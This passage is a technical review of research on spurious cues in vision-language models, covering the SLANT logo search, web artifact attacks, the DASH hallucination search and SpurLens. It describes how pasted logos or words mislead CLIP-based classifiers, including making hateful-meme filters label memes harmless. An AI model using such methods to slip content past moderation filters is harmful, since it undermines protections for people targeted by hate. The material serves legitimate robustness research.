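The second step takes almost all the computing time. Testing 87,000 logos on 500 task images requires 87,000 × 500 = 43.5 million passes through the image encoder, which takes about 12 hours at 1,000 images per second. There is no exact shortcut, because the embedding of an edited image is not the sum of the embeddings of the photo and the logo. But a zero-shot model can reuse the resulting image embeddings for every target label that uses these images, because each one can be compared with any number of text embeddings. A new model or a new set of images requires running all the passes again.

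The human work is much smaller. One team member filtered the logos in less than two minutes per target, or about two seconds per logo. The three experiments had 17 or 18 targets between them, so the filtering took roughly half an hour for a search that involved tens of thousands of logos. Two seconds is enough to spot a drawing of a traffic light, but not to decide a case like the Apple logo and the label "iPod". Nobody checked whether a second person would have removed the same logos.

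### What a high score can mean

A logo's score includes every image that receives the target label, whatever the reason. An invented example with faces and the label "cruel" separates the possible reasons:

| Version of the images | Share labelled "cruel" |
|---|---|
| No edit | 40% |
| Grey square in the corner | 43% |
| Random logo in the corner | 44% |
| High-scoring logo in the corner | 95% |

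The score is 95%, but the model already chose "cruel" for 40% of the unedited faces. Covering a corner adds three points, and placing any logo there adds one more. Only the remaining 51 points depend on which logo is used. Because the 40% is the same for every logo, subtracting it would not change the ranking or the 50 logos the search returns. The subtraction matters when a score is reported as the size of an effect or compared with scores for other labels.

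Qraitem and colleagues ran a control with random logos, which rules out the possibility that the large effects come simply from covering part of the picture. But the control compares two groups of logos, so it does not show that each of the 50 works. It also does not separate the effect of a logo's design from that of its colours. Several of the logos found for "traffic light" combine the colours of the signal, and a shapeless patch in the same colours might have worked as well. Pasting scrambled copies of the high-scoring logos would test this, because scrambling would keep the colours but remove the design.

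Another difficulty arises if D includes images to which the target label truly applies. Suppose half of a set of memes are harmless, and a classifier labels 80% of those and 30% of the hateful ones "harmless", or 55% overall, before any logo is added. One logo might raise the 80% to 100% without affecting the hateful memes, while another raises the 30% to 50% without affecting the harmless ones. Both logos score 65%, but the first makes the classifier more accurate, while the second makes it miss more hateful memes. Scoring on hateful memes alone would distinguish them, giving 30% for the first and 50% for the second.

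With so many logos, some will also score well by chance. If every logo in the bank had a true score of 10%, random variation over 500 images would still give the top 50 scores of about 14% or higher. This variation could explain small effects measured on the same images used for the search, but the effects reported for SLANT are much larger, and for the memes, the search used training images while the results came from a separate test set.

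### Hateful memes

The first experiment searched for logos that make content-moderation systems classify a meme as harmless. It used the Hateful Memes dataset, whose hateful content mainly targets religion, race, disability and sex. All three classifiers build on CLIP embeddings. CLIP Sum adds the image and text embeddings and passes the result through a small trained layer. Hate-CLIPper instead multiplies the components of one embedding by those of the other. ISSUES turns the image into an artificial word that the text encoder can process and adds a further trained network.

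Qraitem and colleagues pasted up to four logos on each meme and measured accuracy and the true positive rate, here the share of hateful memes that a classifier flags. Both fell as the number of logos rose. For CLIP Sum and ISSUES, accuracy approached 50% and the true positive rate came close to zero. These two classifiers had begun to label nearly every meme harmless, so they were right only about the harmless ones. Random guessing would also give an accuracy of about 50%, but it would flag about half of the hateful memes. Someone could deliberately add such logos to hateful memes to get them past a filter.

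The logos had no visible connection with harmlessness. Their effect may not even come from an association in web data, because these classifiers, unlike a zero-shot model, learned "harmless" from the memes in the training set. Adding a logo could move an image's embedding towards a feature common among the harmless training memes, such as a certain style of picture.

The two measures also don't show how much of their ability to tell hateful memes from harmless ones the classifiers lost. Each classifier scores how hateful a meme is and flags those above a threshold, which the team had set on unedited images. If a logo lowered every meme's score by the same amount, hateful memes would still rank above harmless ones, and a lower threshold would recover the lost accuracy. No threshold would help if the logo scrambled the order. A measure of ranking would distinguish these cases. Either way, a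 new threshold would do little for a deployed filter, because it would have to apply the same one to images with and without the logo.

### Four ImageNet classes

The second experiment targeted the ImageNet classes "traffic light", "parachute", "iPod" and "starfish", using a zero-shot CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. Most of the logos found were related to their label in meaning or colour, unlike those found for the memes. Overall accuracy fell substantially as the number of pasted logos rose. Precision for the target class (for example, the share of images the model labelled "traffic light" that do show one) fell further and in some cases approached zero.

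Precision for a class can collapse even when a logo changes the model's predictions for few images, because ImageNet has so many classes. Its validation set has 50,000 images, of which 50 show a traffic light. In a hypothetical example, the model correctly labels 45 of these and wrongly labels 5 other images "traffic light", for a precision of 90%. If adding a logo makes the model predict "traffic light" for 5% of the other 49,950 images, or about 2,500, precision drops to 45 / 2,545, or 1.8%, while overall accuracy falls by at most about five points. The drop in overall accuracy therefore better indicates how many images a logo affects.

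### Negative adjectives for faces

In the third experiment, CLIP had to choose between two opposite adjectives, such as "greedy" and "generous", for a photo of a person. GPT-4 supplied the 12 or 13 pairs (the paper gives both numbers). Qraitem and colleagues averaged the model's output over 11 phrasings, such as "This is a photo of a {} person." They tested two ViT-B/32 CLIP models, one trained on LAION data and the other on OpenAI's. The faces came from two datasets, FairFace, with 108,501 images, and UTKFace, with 20,000.

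With more logos, the average share of faces given the negative adjective approached 100% for both models and on both datasets. In one breakdown by adjective, the first logo alone raised the share for "greedy" by 40% and for "cruel" by almost 60%, bringing "cruel" close to 100%. If these are percentage points, the model must have chosen "cruel" for around 40% of faces before anyone added a logo. A face is no evidence of cruelty, so there is no correct share to compare this with, and the experiment can only measure how far a logo moves the answer.

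Offering only two labels makes the model's answers easier to change. The model cannot answer "neither", so a logo that makes an image slightly less similar to "generous" counts the same as one that makes it more similar to "greedy". A model that picks "greedy" in this test might never use the word in a free description of the person.

Qraitem and colleagues are concerned that companies' logos might lead a model to judge people negatively, but the search is not well suited to showing this. Among 87,000 logos, some will lie far towards both ends of almost any scale, such as "greedy" to "generous", and this search kept only the negative end. Finding a particular company's logo there shows that the model responds to that logo, but not that it generally associates the company with negative traits. Testing that would require choosing the company first, pasting its logo on the same faces, and comparing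 the results for all the adjectives with those for its competitors' logos.

### From CLIP to LLaVA

Qraitem and colleagues used LLaVA, an open multimodal language model with a CLIP encoder, to test whether the language model corrects the encoder's mistakes. They searched for logos using only LLaVA's encoder, then showed the edited faces to the whole model. They asked "is this person (1) Greedy or (2) Generous?" and looked for the option number in the reply. The share of negative answers rose with the number of logos, so the language model did not fully override the logos' effect on the encoder.

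The order of the options could also explain the increase, because the negative adjective comes first in this example and language models often favour an option for its position. A constant preference for the first option would raise the share of negative answers both with and without logos, so it could not explain the increase. But if pasted logos made the model less certain, and it chose the first option when uncertain, the share would rise even if the model did not associate the logos with greed. Asking each question twice, with the options in both orders, would rule this out.

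The experiments cover only tasks in which the model chooses among given labels, and Qraitem and colleagues leave open whether logos also distort captions. They note that the associations may change when developers retrain a model on newer web data, because marketing campaigns and public opinion change the contexts in which a logo appears. A list of harmful logos therefore applies to only one version of a model, and developers have to repeat the search for the next version.

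### Separating text from graphics

Logos often contain words, and the SLANT results do not separate a model's response to the words from its response to the shapes and colours. A year later, the same four researchers separated the two in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025), which extended the search to "artifacts", their term for any text or graphic that someone could paste onto an image.

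The bank again consisted of the top 1% of CC12M, about 87,000 images, this time for broader prompts such as "a photo of a graphic". In a manual check of 1,000 images, fewer than 2% did not belong, a more reliable estimate than the earlier check of 200 gave. A text-recognition program then separated the graphics that contain text from those that do not. The words it read, printed on their own, became a third kind of candidate. The search excluded words that exactly matched a label because earlier work had already shown that writing a wrong label on an image misleads CLIP.

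The paper calls the remaining words "unrelated text", but many of the most effective ones were misspellings of the label or words close to it in meaning. A misspelled label misleads the model largely because the model can roughly read the word and gives it too much weight. Graphics without text are better evidence that a model has linked a label to something irrelevant, although even these often shared a colour or a loosely related subject with the label.

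### A stricter measure of success

The new score uses the same formula as SLANT's score but is calculated only on images from other classes. If the target is "smiling", the search pastes artifacts only onto images of people who are not smiling. An artifact can therefore no longer raise its score by helping the model recognise true members of the target class, which was the problem with the harmless memes.

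Qraitem and colleagues needed as few as 10 images per class for this step, because estimates of an artifact's effect settled quickly as the sample grew. The number of encoder passes grows with the number of labels. In a task with two labels, there are 10 images outside the target class, so testing 87,000 artifacts on them takes 870,000 passes. With 211 countries as labels, there are 2,100 such images, and the search for one target takes about 183 million passes.

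Ten images give a rough ranking at best. If every artifact had a true success rate of 10%, about 140 of the 87,000 would mislead the model on five or more of the ten images by luck. The researchers therefore measured the final success rate on separate test images. Artifacts that ranked high by luck do badly on those images, so luck in the search lowers the reported success rates compared with what a more thorough search would have found.

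The final measurement also checks for covering the picture, one image at a time. A blank mask takes the place of the artifact, and the image counts only if the model still classifies it correctly. The success rate is then

success rate = (kept images that the model assigns to the target when the artifact is present) / (all kept images)

Suppose the model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly with the mask in place, and the artifact changes its answer to the target label for 60 of those 80. The success rate is 60 / 80, or 75%. This rate excludes the other 20 images, so it doesn't mean that the artifact misleads 75% of all images.

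This is stronger evidence than a comparison of averages, because a covered detail cannot explain the mistake in any image that counts. However, because a blank mask is less eye-catching than a graphic, the check does not show how often another graphic in the same place would have produced the same answer. SLANT's comparison with random logos tests this, so the two controls would work best together. The team also chose each artifact's position for the greatest effect before the final measurement. The success rates therefore reflect a deliberate attempt to mislead the model, and logos in ordinary photographs would presumably mislead it less often.

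### Which models the artifacts misled

The five tasks were to predict gender and age on FairFace, smiling on CelebA, aircraft type, and the country where a photo was taken. Success rates for misleading the models reached 90%. Printed words misled them most, followed by graphics with text and then graphics without text. When Qraitem and colleagues combined words with a graphic, success came close to 100% in some cases. The artifacts were a tenth of the image's size, and shrinking or fading them weakened all three kinds, especially graphics without text. The small or faint logos common in ordinary photographs should therefore have much less effect than these results suggest.

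In the conference slides for *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem and colleagues report that the words found by the search misled models more often than earlier attacks that used the label's own name. This seems odd, because those words are only near-matches for the label. The likely reason is that the search picks the best of many words, some of which may suit a particular encoder unusually well, while an attack that uses the label's name has only one word to try.

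OpenAI's CLIP was the most vulnerable of the models compared. LLaVA and SigLIP were moderately less vulnerable, and about equally so. SigLIP learns by judging each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch, whereas CLIP learns by picking the right caption from a batch. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that SigLIP's method may reinforce spurious associations less, and that LLaVA benefited from further training on cleaner images with fewer logos. They tested neither explanation. SigLIP and CLIP also differ in training data, which could account for the gap between them instead.

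Filtering the training data for quality made models trained on DataComp only slightly less vulnerable than models trained on LAION. DataComp's filters select for image quality and similarity to good benchmark images, and neither criterion removes logos or printed words. The training experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest a different filter that detects captions repeating the words in the picture.

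Artifacts had more effect on predictions of gender, age and smiling than on predictions of aircraft and countries. Qraitem and colleagues suggest this is because text on the web appears especially often with human subjects. But the tasks also have different numbers of labels, which makes the results difficult to compare. To make a model predict "smiling", an artifact has to raise that label's score above one other, whereas to make it predict a particular country, it has to raise that country's score above 210 others. A fair comparison would use the same number of labels for people and objects.

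Text alone was the most effective type of artifact in classification, but graphics with text were more effective when the model had to match images to captions. *Supplementary for Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a test on Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, in which the model has to find the right caption for an image. Graphics with text succeeded in 83.4% of cases, graphics without text in 63.8% and text alone in 63.4%. A caption is a full sentence, so a single printed word may match it less closely than it matches a one-word label.

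### Larger encoders

Attacks using printed words succeeded more often on ViT-L/14 than on the smaller models, which Qraitem and colleagues attribute to its better ability to read. This seems to conflict with *From What to How* (2025), a study of the internal components of CLIP models, which found that larger models consistently handled spurious cues better.

That study looked for components that contribute more to confident predictions of an ImageNet class than the class's own training images would suggest. The researchers inspected these components by hand and found over 220 failures of four kinds: labels with two meanings, compound nouns, text in the image, and spurious visual cues. They then combined such cases with 50 artifacts already known from ImageNet and measured how well each model separates them from true images of the class. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly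 chosen true image scores higher for the label than a randomly chosen misleading one. CLIP did better on spurious cues than simple classifiers trained for the task, but considerably worse on ambiguous labels and text.

The two findings can both be true because AUROC compares different images for one label, while classification compares different labels for one image. Suppose that a photo of a traffic light has a similarity of 0.30 with the label "traffic light", and a photo of a dog with a misleading word on it has a similarity of 0.27 with "traffic light" and 0.25 with "dog". The two images are ranked correctly for "traffic light", which is what AUROC measures, but the dog photo is still misclassified as a traffic light. A larger model can therefore improve its AUROC and still become easier to mislead with text when it classifies images.

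### Transfer between models

Artifacts found with one model usually worked on others. Qraitem and colleagues report that they remain up to 90% effective, though this is the result for the best pair of models, not an average. Success rates dropped most when they tested artifacts from other models on SigLIP, but were still substantial.

Transfer makes the search useful for models that are expensive to run or available only through a company's service. A researcher can search the whole bank on a small open model and test only the best few hundred candidates on the target model. This will miss any cue that affects only the target model, and the drop on SigLIP suggests that such cues may be more common when the two models were trained differently.

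Transfer between models does not prove that the associations come from web data, even though the models learned from overlapping parts of the web. The SLANT paper by Qraitem and colleagues describes spurious logos as a result of logos and labels appearing together in that data, but neither search tests this explanation. The candidates come from CC12M, whereas the models learned from LAION, DataComp or OpenAI's unpublished data, so a logo that changes predictions may never have appeared in a model's training images. It may instead look like the target, as a red, yellow and green emblem looks like a traffic light, and such a resemblance would mislead several models even if none had seen the emblem.

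A successful logo therefore shows that the model associates it with the label, but not where the association came from. To find out, a researcher would have to search the model's own training images for copies of the logo and count how many of their captions mention the label, much as Girrbach and colleagues counted men and women for each word.

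## Searching billions of images for scenes that make a model see absent objects

SLANT can paste a logo onto any photo, but it can't do the same with a whole scene, such as a harbour or an industrial kitchen. To find scenes that mislead a model, researchers need photographs that already show them. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searches the web collection Re-LAION-5B for real images in which a multimodal language model reports an object that isn't there, an error usually called object hallucination. *DASH* asks the model whether it can see a given object in the image and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.

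The standard test, POPE, uses the same kind of question with photographs from COCO, a labelled collection of everyday scenes, and has become too easy. PaliGemma-3B, a small open model from Google, answered "yes" to only 137 of POPE's 4,500 questions about absent objects. Augustin and colleagues checked those photographs and found that 35 did contain the object and 31 were unclear, which leaves 71 definite errors, or 1.6% of the 4,500 questions. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) corrected the benchmark's labels in *RePOPE* and found that many models still score above 90% both when the object is present and when it is absent. But COCO covers a limited range of scenes, and a model that does well on them may fail on others.

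### Text queries

DASH has two ways of choosing what to search for. The first, DASH-LLM, prompts a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to name things that often appear in pictures with the object. Llama then writes a list of 50 descriptions of images that contain only these things, without mentioning the object or any part of it. The first list sometimes names the object or repeats itself, so a second prompt asks for a corrected one. For "dam", an acceptable description might be "a calm reservoir between wooded hills" (an invented example).

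This search finds associations that a language model is likely to suggest. For "fireboat", it returned photos of police using water cannons, and for "academic gown", it returned university seals. But Llama would be unlikely to suggest that a vision-language model might mistake beads for a leopard.

### Image queries

The second variant, DASH-OPT, can find such cases because it uses the tested model's own answers to make the queries. It starts from Llama's 50 descriptions and turns each into a picture with a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. Three inputs determine the picture: the random noise that the generator starts from and two encodings of the description. If C stands for these inputs and q(C) for the resulting picture, DASH-OPT adjusts C to make the sum of two losses as small as possible:

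L_model(C) = −log p_model("yes" | q(C), question)

L_detector(C) = −log(1 − p_detector(object | q(C)))

The first loss falls as the tested model becomes more likely to answer "yes". The second rises as an object detector, OWLv2, becomes more confident that the object is in the picture. OWLv2 takes the name of any object and draws boxes where it finds one, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. DASH uses the highest confidence and, when calculating the loss, treats it as zero if it is below 0.05.

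Both losses are necessary, as three invented pictures for "dam" show:

| Picture | Model's probability of "yes" | Detector's confidence | First loss | Second loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooded hills | 0.10 | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.00 | 2.30 |
| An actual dam | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 2.35 |
| A misty lake | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

With the first loss alone, the easiest way to get a "yes" would be to draw a dam. The second loss penalizes that as heavily as a picture to which the model answers "no", so the search favors the misty lake, which has no dam but still gets a "yes".

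DASH-OPT takes 25 steps, each changing C slightly to lower the sum, and keeps the best picture from those steps. Working through the generator keeps the picture close to a natural image, which matters because the picture is then used to find real photographs. Changing the pixels directly would be simpler, but it tends to produce noise that fools the model without looking like anything.

For "leopard", one description mentioned only the cracks and fissures of a rock, but the optimised picture contained beads. The search then found real photos of beads in which PaliGemma reported a leopard. For "bathtub", the optimisation changed a shelf of scented lotions into a person shopping for bath bombs, and PaliGemma also reported a bathtub in real photos of bath bombs.

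Each picture takes 50 to 60 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor. One model requires 50 pictures for each of 380 objects, or 19,000 in total, which takes about 11 to 13 days on a single processor.

### From 50 queries to clusters

Both variants then use the same index, which stores an embedding of each image in the collection. The CLIP-type model OpenCLIP ViT-H computed these embeddings in advance, so the index accepts either a description or a picture as a query and returns the images with the most similar embeddings. The search for one object has four steps:

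1. Each of the 50 queries retrieves its 20 nearest neighbours, for a total of 1,000 images.
2. An image survives only if the detector's confidence that it contains the object is no higher than 0.1 and the tested model nevertheless answers "yes".
3. Each survivor becomes a query itself and retrieves 50 more images, which go through the same two filters.
4. The procedure removes near-duplicates and groups the remaining images into clusters.

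The first round searches widely for misleading scenes, and the second gathers more examples of each scene found. Even if all 1,000 images survived the first round, the tested model would process at most 51,000 images per object, about a hundred-thousandth of the collection.

The last step uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look. DASH first drops any image whose similarity to another is above 0.9, because up to 30% of the original LAION collection may be duplicates and a popular picture could otherwise form a cluster by itself. It sorts the rest into small groups by the first-round image that led to them. It then repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their images, until no two groups are within 0.6 of each other.

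For "dam" and LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna, a successor to LLaVA that uses Vicuna as its language model, the text queries produced 4 clusters with 84 images. The image queries produced 10 clusters with 186 images.

### Results for 380 objects

Augustin and colleagues applied DASH to PaliGemma-3B and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, one with the language model Vicuna and one with Mistral. The 380 objects came from existing image datasets. The *DASH* abstract reports more than 19,000 clusters with 950,000 images in total. The rows of the paper's table, where image counts are rounded, add up to 19,281 clusters and 947,700 images, which matches the abstract to within rounding. Each combination of object and model has an average of about 17 clusters and 830 images, with 49 images per cluster, so "dam" is a modest case.

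Some clusters show things that plausibly appear near the object, such as snowshoes for "dogsled". Others seem to depend on the object's name. The search for "ptarmigan", a bird, returned many mountain landscapes, and several American mountains and ridges are called Ptarmigan. A model could learn this error from web captions that name the mountain under a photo with no bird. Similarly, "beehive" led to portraits of women, probably because it is also a hairstyle. A third kind of cluster depends on appearance. PaliGemma reported a puck in photos of stacked oranges, and LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna reported strawberries in photos of red and green wreaths.

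How often an object and a scene appear together would explain the dogsleds but not the oranges. Many clusters have no obvious explanation. For "Baumkuchen", a German layered cake, LLaVA-NeXT Mistral produced one cluster of 111 images with fountain pens and another of 66 with wooden kitchen utensils.

Augustin and colleagues grouped objects by how often they appear in OpenImages, a large labelled image collection. All three models hallucinated rare objects much more readily than common ones, although only PaliGemma had trained on this collection. For common objects, the image queries found considerably more errors than the text queries did, which suggests that the remaining errors are harder to guess.

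### What membership of a cluster means

Unlike images with pasted logos, these photographs are unedited, so the errors could occur in ordinary use. However, the filter removes every image that received a "no", so the size of a cluster does not show how often the scene misleads the model.

Suppose the collection contains 10,000 photos of harbours and the model reports a dam in 1% of them. The search could return a cluster of up to 100 harbours, all errors, even though the model is right about the other 99%. The share of retrieved images that pass the filter would be more informative, much like SLANT's score.

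The findings for rare objects have another possible explanation. A model that has learned little about the word "Baumkuchen" might answer "yes" for almost any picture that doesn't clearly rule one out. Researchers could test this by asking about several equally rare objects in the same images. If the model also answered "yes" when asked whether the fountain pen images contained a barracouta, the errors would come from a general tendency to say "yes" rather than an association between fountain pens and Baumkuchen.

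A cluster also doesn't show which feature is responsible. The photos of bath bombs share bright colours, round shapes and shop displays, and any of these could produce the "yes". A person has to look at each cluster, guess the feature, then test the guess by editing the images. At ten seconds per cluster, just looking at all 19,281 clusters would take about 54 hours.

### Checking the detector by hand

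The search relies on an object detector to decide that an object is absent, so when the detector misses an object, the model's correct answer is counted as an error. To measure how often this happens, Augustin and colleagues labelled ten random images per object from the image-query search on PaliGemma, about 3,800 in total. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous.

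At least 87% of the images were therefore genuine errors. If the same rates held for the whole collection, about 49,000 of the 947,700 images would contain the object and 74,000 would be ambiguous. These estimates are rough because the check covered one model and one variant, and weighted every object equally, regardless of how many images the search had found for it.

For most objects, the detector made no mistakes in the sample, and its errors were concentrated in a few categories. It missed clearly visible pots and faucets, did not count vans or trucks as cars, and failed to recognise plush mice and coloured eggs. Mountain bikes were often too small for it to detect. The average therefore supports trusting the totals, but not the results for every object. The "faucet" images, for example, need checking before those results are used.

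Some of the ambiguity comes from the labels. In one of the datasets, "soccer" means the ball, so the right answer for a photo of a referee is unclear.

### Other models and the DASH-B benchmark

Augustin and colleagues also showed the images to seven other models, which hallucinated on some of them. The search keeps only images for which the model it uses answers "yes", so that model's hallucination rate is 100% and no other model's can be higher.

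For easier comparisons, they assembled a fixed benchmark, DASH-B. It covers 70 objects and has 1,341 images that the search found, none of which contains the object in question, along with 1,341 images that do contain it. A model that always answers "yes" would score 50%. On their project page, Augustin and colleagues rank 18 models, including these:

| Model | "Yes" when object is present (%) | "Yes" when object is absent (%) | Accuracy (%) |
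|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 | 23.0 | 86.3 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 97.8 | 42.7 | 77.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 90.1 | 39.8 | 75.1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 97.8 | 49.7 | 74.1 |
| Ovis2-8B | 98.0 | 55.2 | 71.4 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 97.7 | 73.6 | 62.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 93.4 | 69.9 | 61.7 |
| Ovis2-2B | 96.1 | 72.7 | 61.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 96.9 | 89.6 | 53.7 |

The three models used in the search are among the bottom four, as expected, because the test was built from their own errors. Their scores therefore can't be compared fairly with the rest. The other models' errors were not used to build the test, yet Ovis2-2B still reported the absent object in 72.7% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, the best of the 18, did so in 23%. These images were chosen to be misleading, so the rate on ordinary photographs is certainly much lower.

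Larger models did not always do better. InternVL2.5 with 78 billion parameters did worse than the 26-billion-parameter version. LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, one of the smallest models tested, rejected absent objects more often than any other model except GPT-4o-mini, though it also missed more of the objects that were present.

The newest scores come from Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FINER*, who tested five models on both POPE and DASH-B:

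| Model | POPE accuracy (%) | DASH-B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OmniLMM-12B | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4 | 74.6 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 88.6 | 68.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 88.2 | 58.0 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 89.5 | 55.8 |

The five models score within about three points of each other on POPE, but on DASH-B their scores span 23 points and their order is nearly reversed. InternVL-3.5-14B is the best on POPE and the worst on DASH-B, so a good POPE score doesn't rule out errors on scenes that make models see absent objects. If InternVL-3.5-14B recognised about 97% of the objects that were present, as InternVL2.5 did, it must have answered "yes" for roughly 85% of those that were absent.

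Small differences between the two tables mean little. LLaVA-1.6 is another name for LLaVA-NeXT, and its 58.0% is between the project page's results for the Vicuna and Mistral versions. Neither table includes a model released in 2026.

### Retraining on the images found

The images can also serve as training data. Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on images that the search had found for it, and it hallucinated less afterwards. The size of the improvement depends on which baseline is used, because the paper reports PaliGemma's original accuracy on DASH-B as 62.0% in one table and 56.4% in two others. Unlike inference-time mitigation, fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights and a new round of training for each model.

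Another problem is that the correct answer for every image found is "no", so a model could improve just by answering "no" more often. Xiao and colleagues trained InternVL-3.5-8B to imitate correct answers to questions about details in a picture. When they used only questions with the answer "no", its accuracy on the corrected version of POPE fell from 91.5% to 69.1%. When they also included questions with the answer "yes", its accuracy was 92.2%.

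Their preferred method instead trains the model to rank a correct answer above an incorrect one, again with both kinds of question. It raised InternVL-3.5-8B's accuracy on DASH-B from 68.3% to 74.5% without using any images from DASH, but lowered LLaVA-1.6's from 58.0% to 57.4%. General training against hallucination can therefore help with these scenes, but most of the errors remain.

### Errors the search cannot find

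Neighbour search works well when the misleading feature dominates the picture, but a small feature may have little influence on the embedding that the index uses. If a watermark in the corner of a lake photo made a model report a dam, the nearest neighbours would be other lakes, most without the watermark. The model would answer "no" to these, so the search would find one or two isolated images instead of a cluster. A bank of logos works better for such cues.

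Another limit is that both variants start from the same 50 descriptions, so they can miss scenes far from all of them. The image queries can move away from their descriptions, as the leopard's beads show, but only towards pictures the generator can draw. More queries would reach more scenes but require proportionally more computation.

The detector also causes the search to miss some errors, most likely in the scenes that look most like the object. The threshold of 0.1 is deliberately strict to keep out most images that do contain the object, but it also discards images without the object when the detector gives them even a fairly low confidence score. If both the detector and the tested model mistook a concrete river wall for a dam, the first filter would remove the image, even though the model's error is a genuine hallucination. The image queries have the same limitation, because the second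 loss steers them away from anything the detector recognises.

DASH also looks only for cases where a model reports an absent object, not for cases where it misses an object that is present, perhaps because the object's usual surroundings are missing. Augustin and colleagues tried the reverse search only as a proof of concept. It needs images in which the detector is confident that the object is present and the model answers "no". If the detector wrongly reports an object, the original search discards the image, but the reverse search counts the model's correct "no" as an error.

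The models tested on DASH-B recognised 90% to 99% of the objects that were present. However, the images with those objects did not come from a search for failures, so a model that overlooks dams in dry valleys could get the same score.

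## Naming candidate cues in words and testing them on images

DASH returns groups of photographs, and a person has to look at each group and guess which feature misled the model. A search can also start with guesses from a language model, which can name things that often appear near a fire hydrant, such as a storm drain. A detector can then sort existing photographs by whether they show a storm drain. If the tested model finds hydrants more often in the photographs that do, the storm drain is a candidate cue.

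### From a list of words to a gap

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automated this procedure for multimodal language models. They need a collection of images in which somebody has already recorded whether the target object is present. The search for one object has five steps:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear in pictures of the target.
2. A program removes duplicates and names that share a word with the target. GPT-4 then answers filtering questions about each remaining cue, such as whether it can exist without the target. This removes parts of the target, such as the screen of a laptop, and things without clear outlines, such as sunlight.
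3. The detector OWLv2 looks for every remaining cue in every image. An image's score for a cue is the highest confidence of any box, or zero if there is no box.
4. For each cue, the tested model receives the K images with the highest scores and the K images with the lowest. It answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the target is in the picture.
5. The gap for the cue is the share of "yes" answers on the high-scoring images minus the share on the low-scoring ones. The cue with the largest gap becomes the result for that object.

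K is 100 for COCO and 50 for ImageNet. If all the images contain the target object, the gap measures how much better the model recognises it when the cue is present. If none of them do, the gap measures how much more often the model hallucinates the object when the cue is present.

The fire hydrant shows both effects. Llama-3.2, an open model from Meta, recognised 96% of hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. Among images without a hydrant, it falsely detected a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes as in random images.

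### Results for five models

The table gives the averages over the COCO objects, using the strongest cue for each object and model. The fifth column measures chance, which the next part explains.

| Model | Recognised with cue (%) | Recognised without cue (%) | Gap (points) | Gap from random rankings (points) | False "yes" with cue (%) | False "yes" without cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
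| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 20.4 | 10.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 16.0 | 8.4 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 15.2 | 8.7 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 96.9 | 86.4 | 10.5 | not published | 6.8 | 0.3 |

Qwen-3.5-9B, released in February 2026, is the newest model tested. It had the smallest recognition gap on COCO, but on 100 ImageNet classes its recognition fell from 97.0% with the cue to 83.3% without it, about twice the drop for the older Qwen2-VL. On ImageNet images that didn't contain the object, it wrongly detected the object in 18.8% of those with the cue and 1.9% of those without. Hosseini and colleagues advise against ranking models by these figures. Each model has its own strongest cues, so the test images differ between models.

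Some individual gaps are much larger than the averages. GPT-4o-mini recognised computer keyboards 67 points more often when the picture had a wrist rest. Qwen-3.5-9B recognised the indri, a lemur, 66 points more often when the picture had a tree. LLaVA-1.6 reported birds that weren't there 18 points more often when the picture had a bird feeder.

The ratios between the hallucination rates are less reliable than the differences. Hosseini and colleagues report a 26-fold increase for GPT-4o-mini on ImageNet, from 0.2% to 5.2%, but any rate between 0.15% and 0.25% rounds to 0.2%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 21 to about 35. They also say the rate on ImageNet rises at least 18-fold for every model, but the figures for Qwen-3.5-9B give an increase of about 10-fold.

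The effect also appears outside yes-or-no questions. When Hosseini and colleagues prompted Qwen2-VL to describe COCO images in detail, its descriptions included the absent object for 8.8% of the images with the cue and 1.4% of those without it.

### How large a gap chance can produce

SpurLens keeps the cue with the largest gap, so chance can inflate the result. The same can happen when a search keeps the top logos from a large bank.

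Suppose a model recognises an object in 80% of images regardless of what else they show. The share it recognises in a random set of 100 images has a standard error of 4 points, so the gap between two such sets has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. The gap for a single useless cue would average zero, but the largest of 16 independent gaps would average about 1.77 standard errors, or 10 points.

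Hosseini and colleagues measured how large a gap random orderings of the images can produce. For each object and model, they shuffled the images into 16 random orders, computed the gap for each and kept the largest. They repeated this 16 times and averaged the results. For GPT-4o-mini on COCO, the random orders gave a gap of 10.6 points, about half of the 20.4 points that SpurLens found.

Subtracting one number from the other doesn't give the true effect. If one cue really changes recognition by 20 points and the others do nothing, that cue will usually be chosen, and chance will add little to its gap. The subtraction would then remove about half of a real effect. It would be better to choose the cue using half of the images and measure its gap on the other half, much as the search for web artifacts used separate test images.

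The baseline may also be slightly too low. GPT-4 proposes 32 cues, and if more than 16 passed the filters, the real search had more chances than the random one to find a large gap. With 32 independent gaps, the invented example would give almost 12 points instead of 10.

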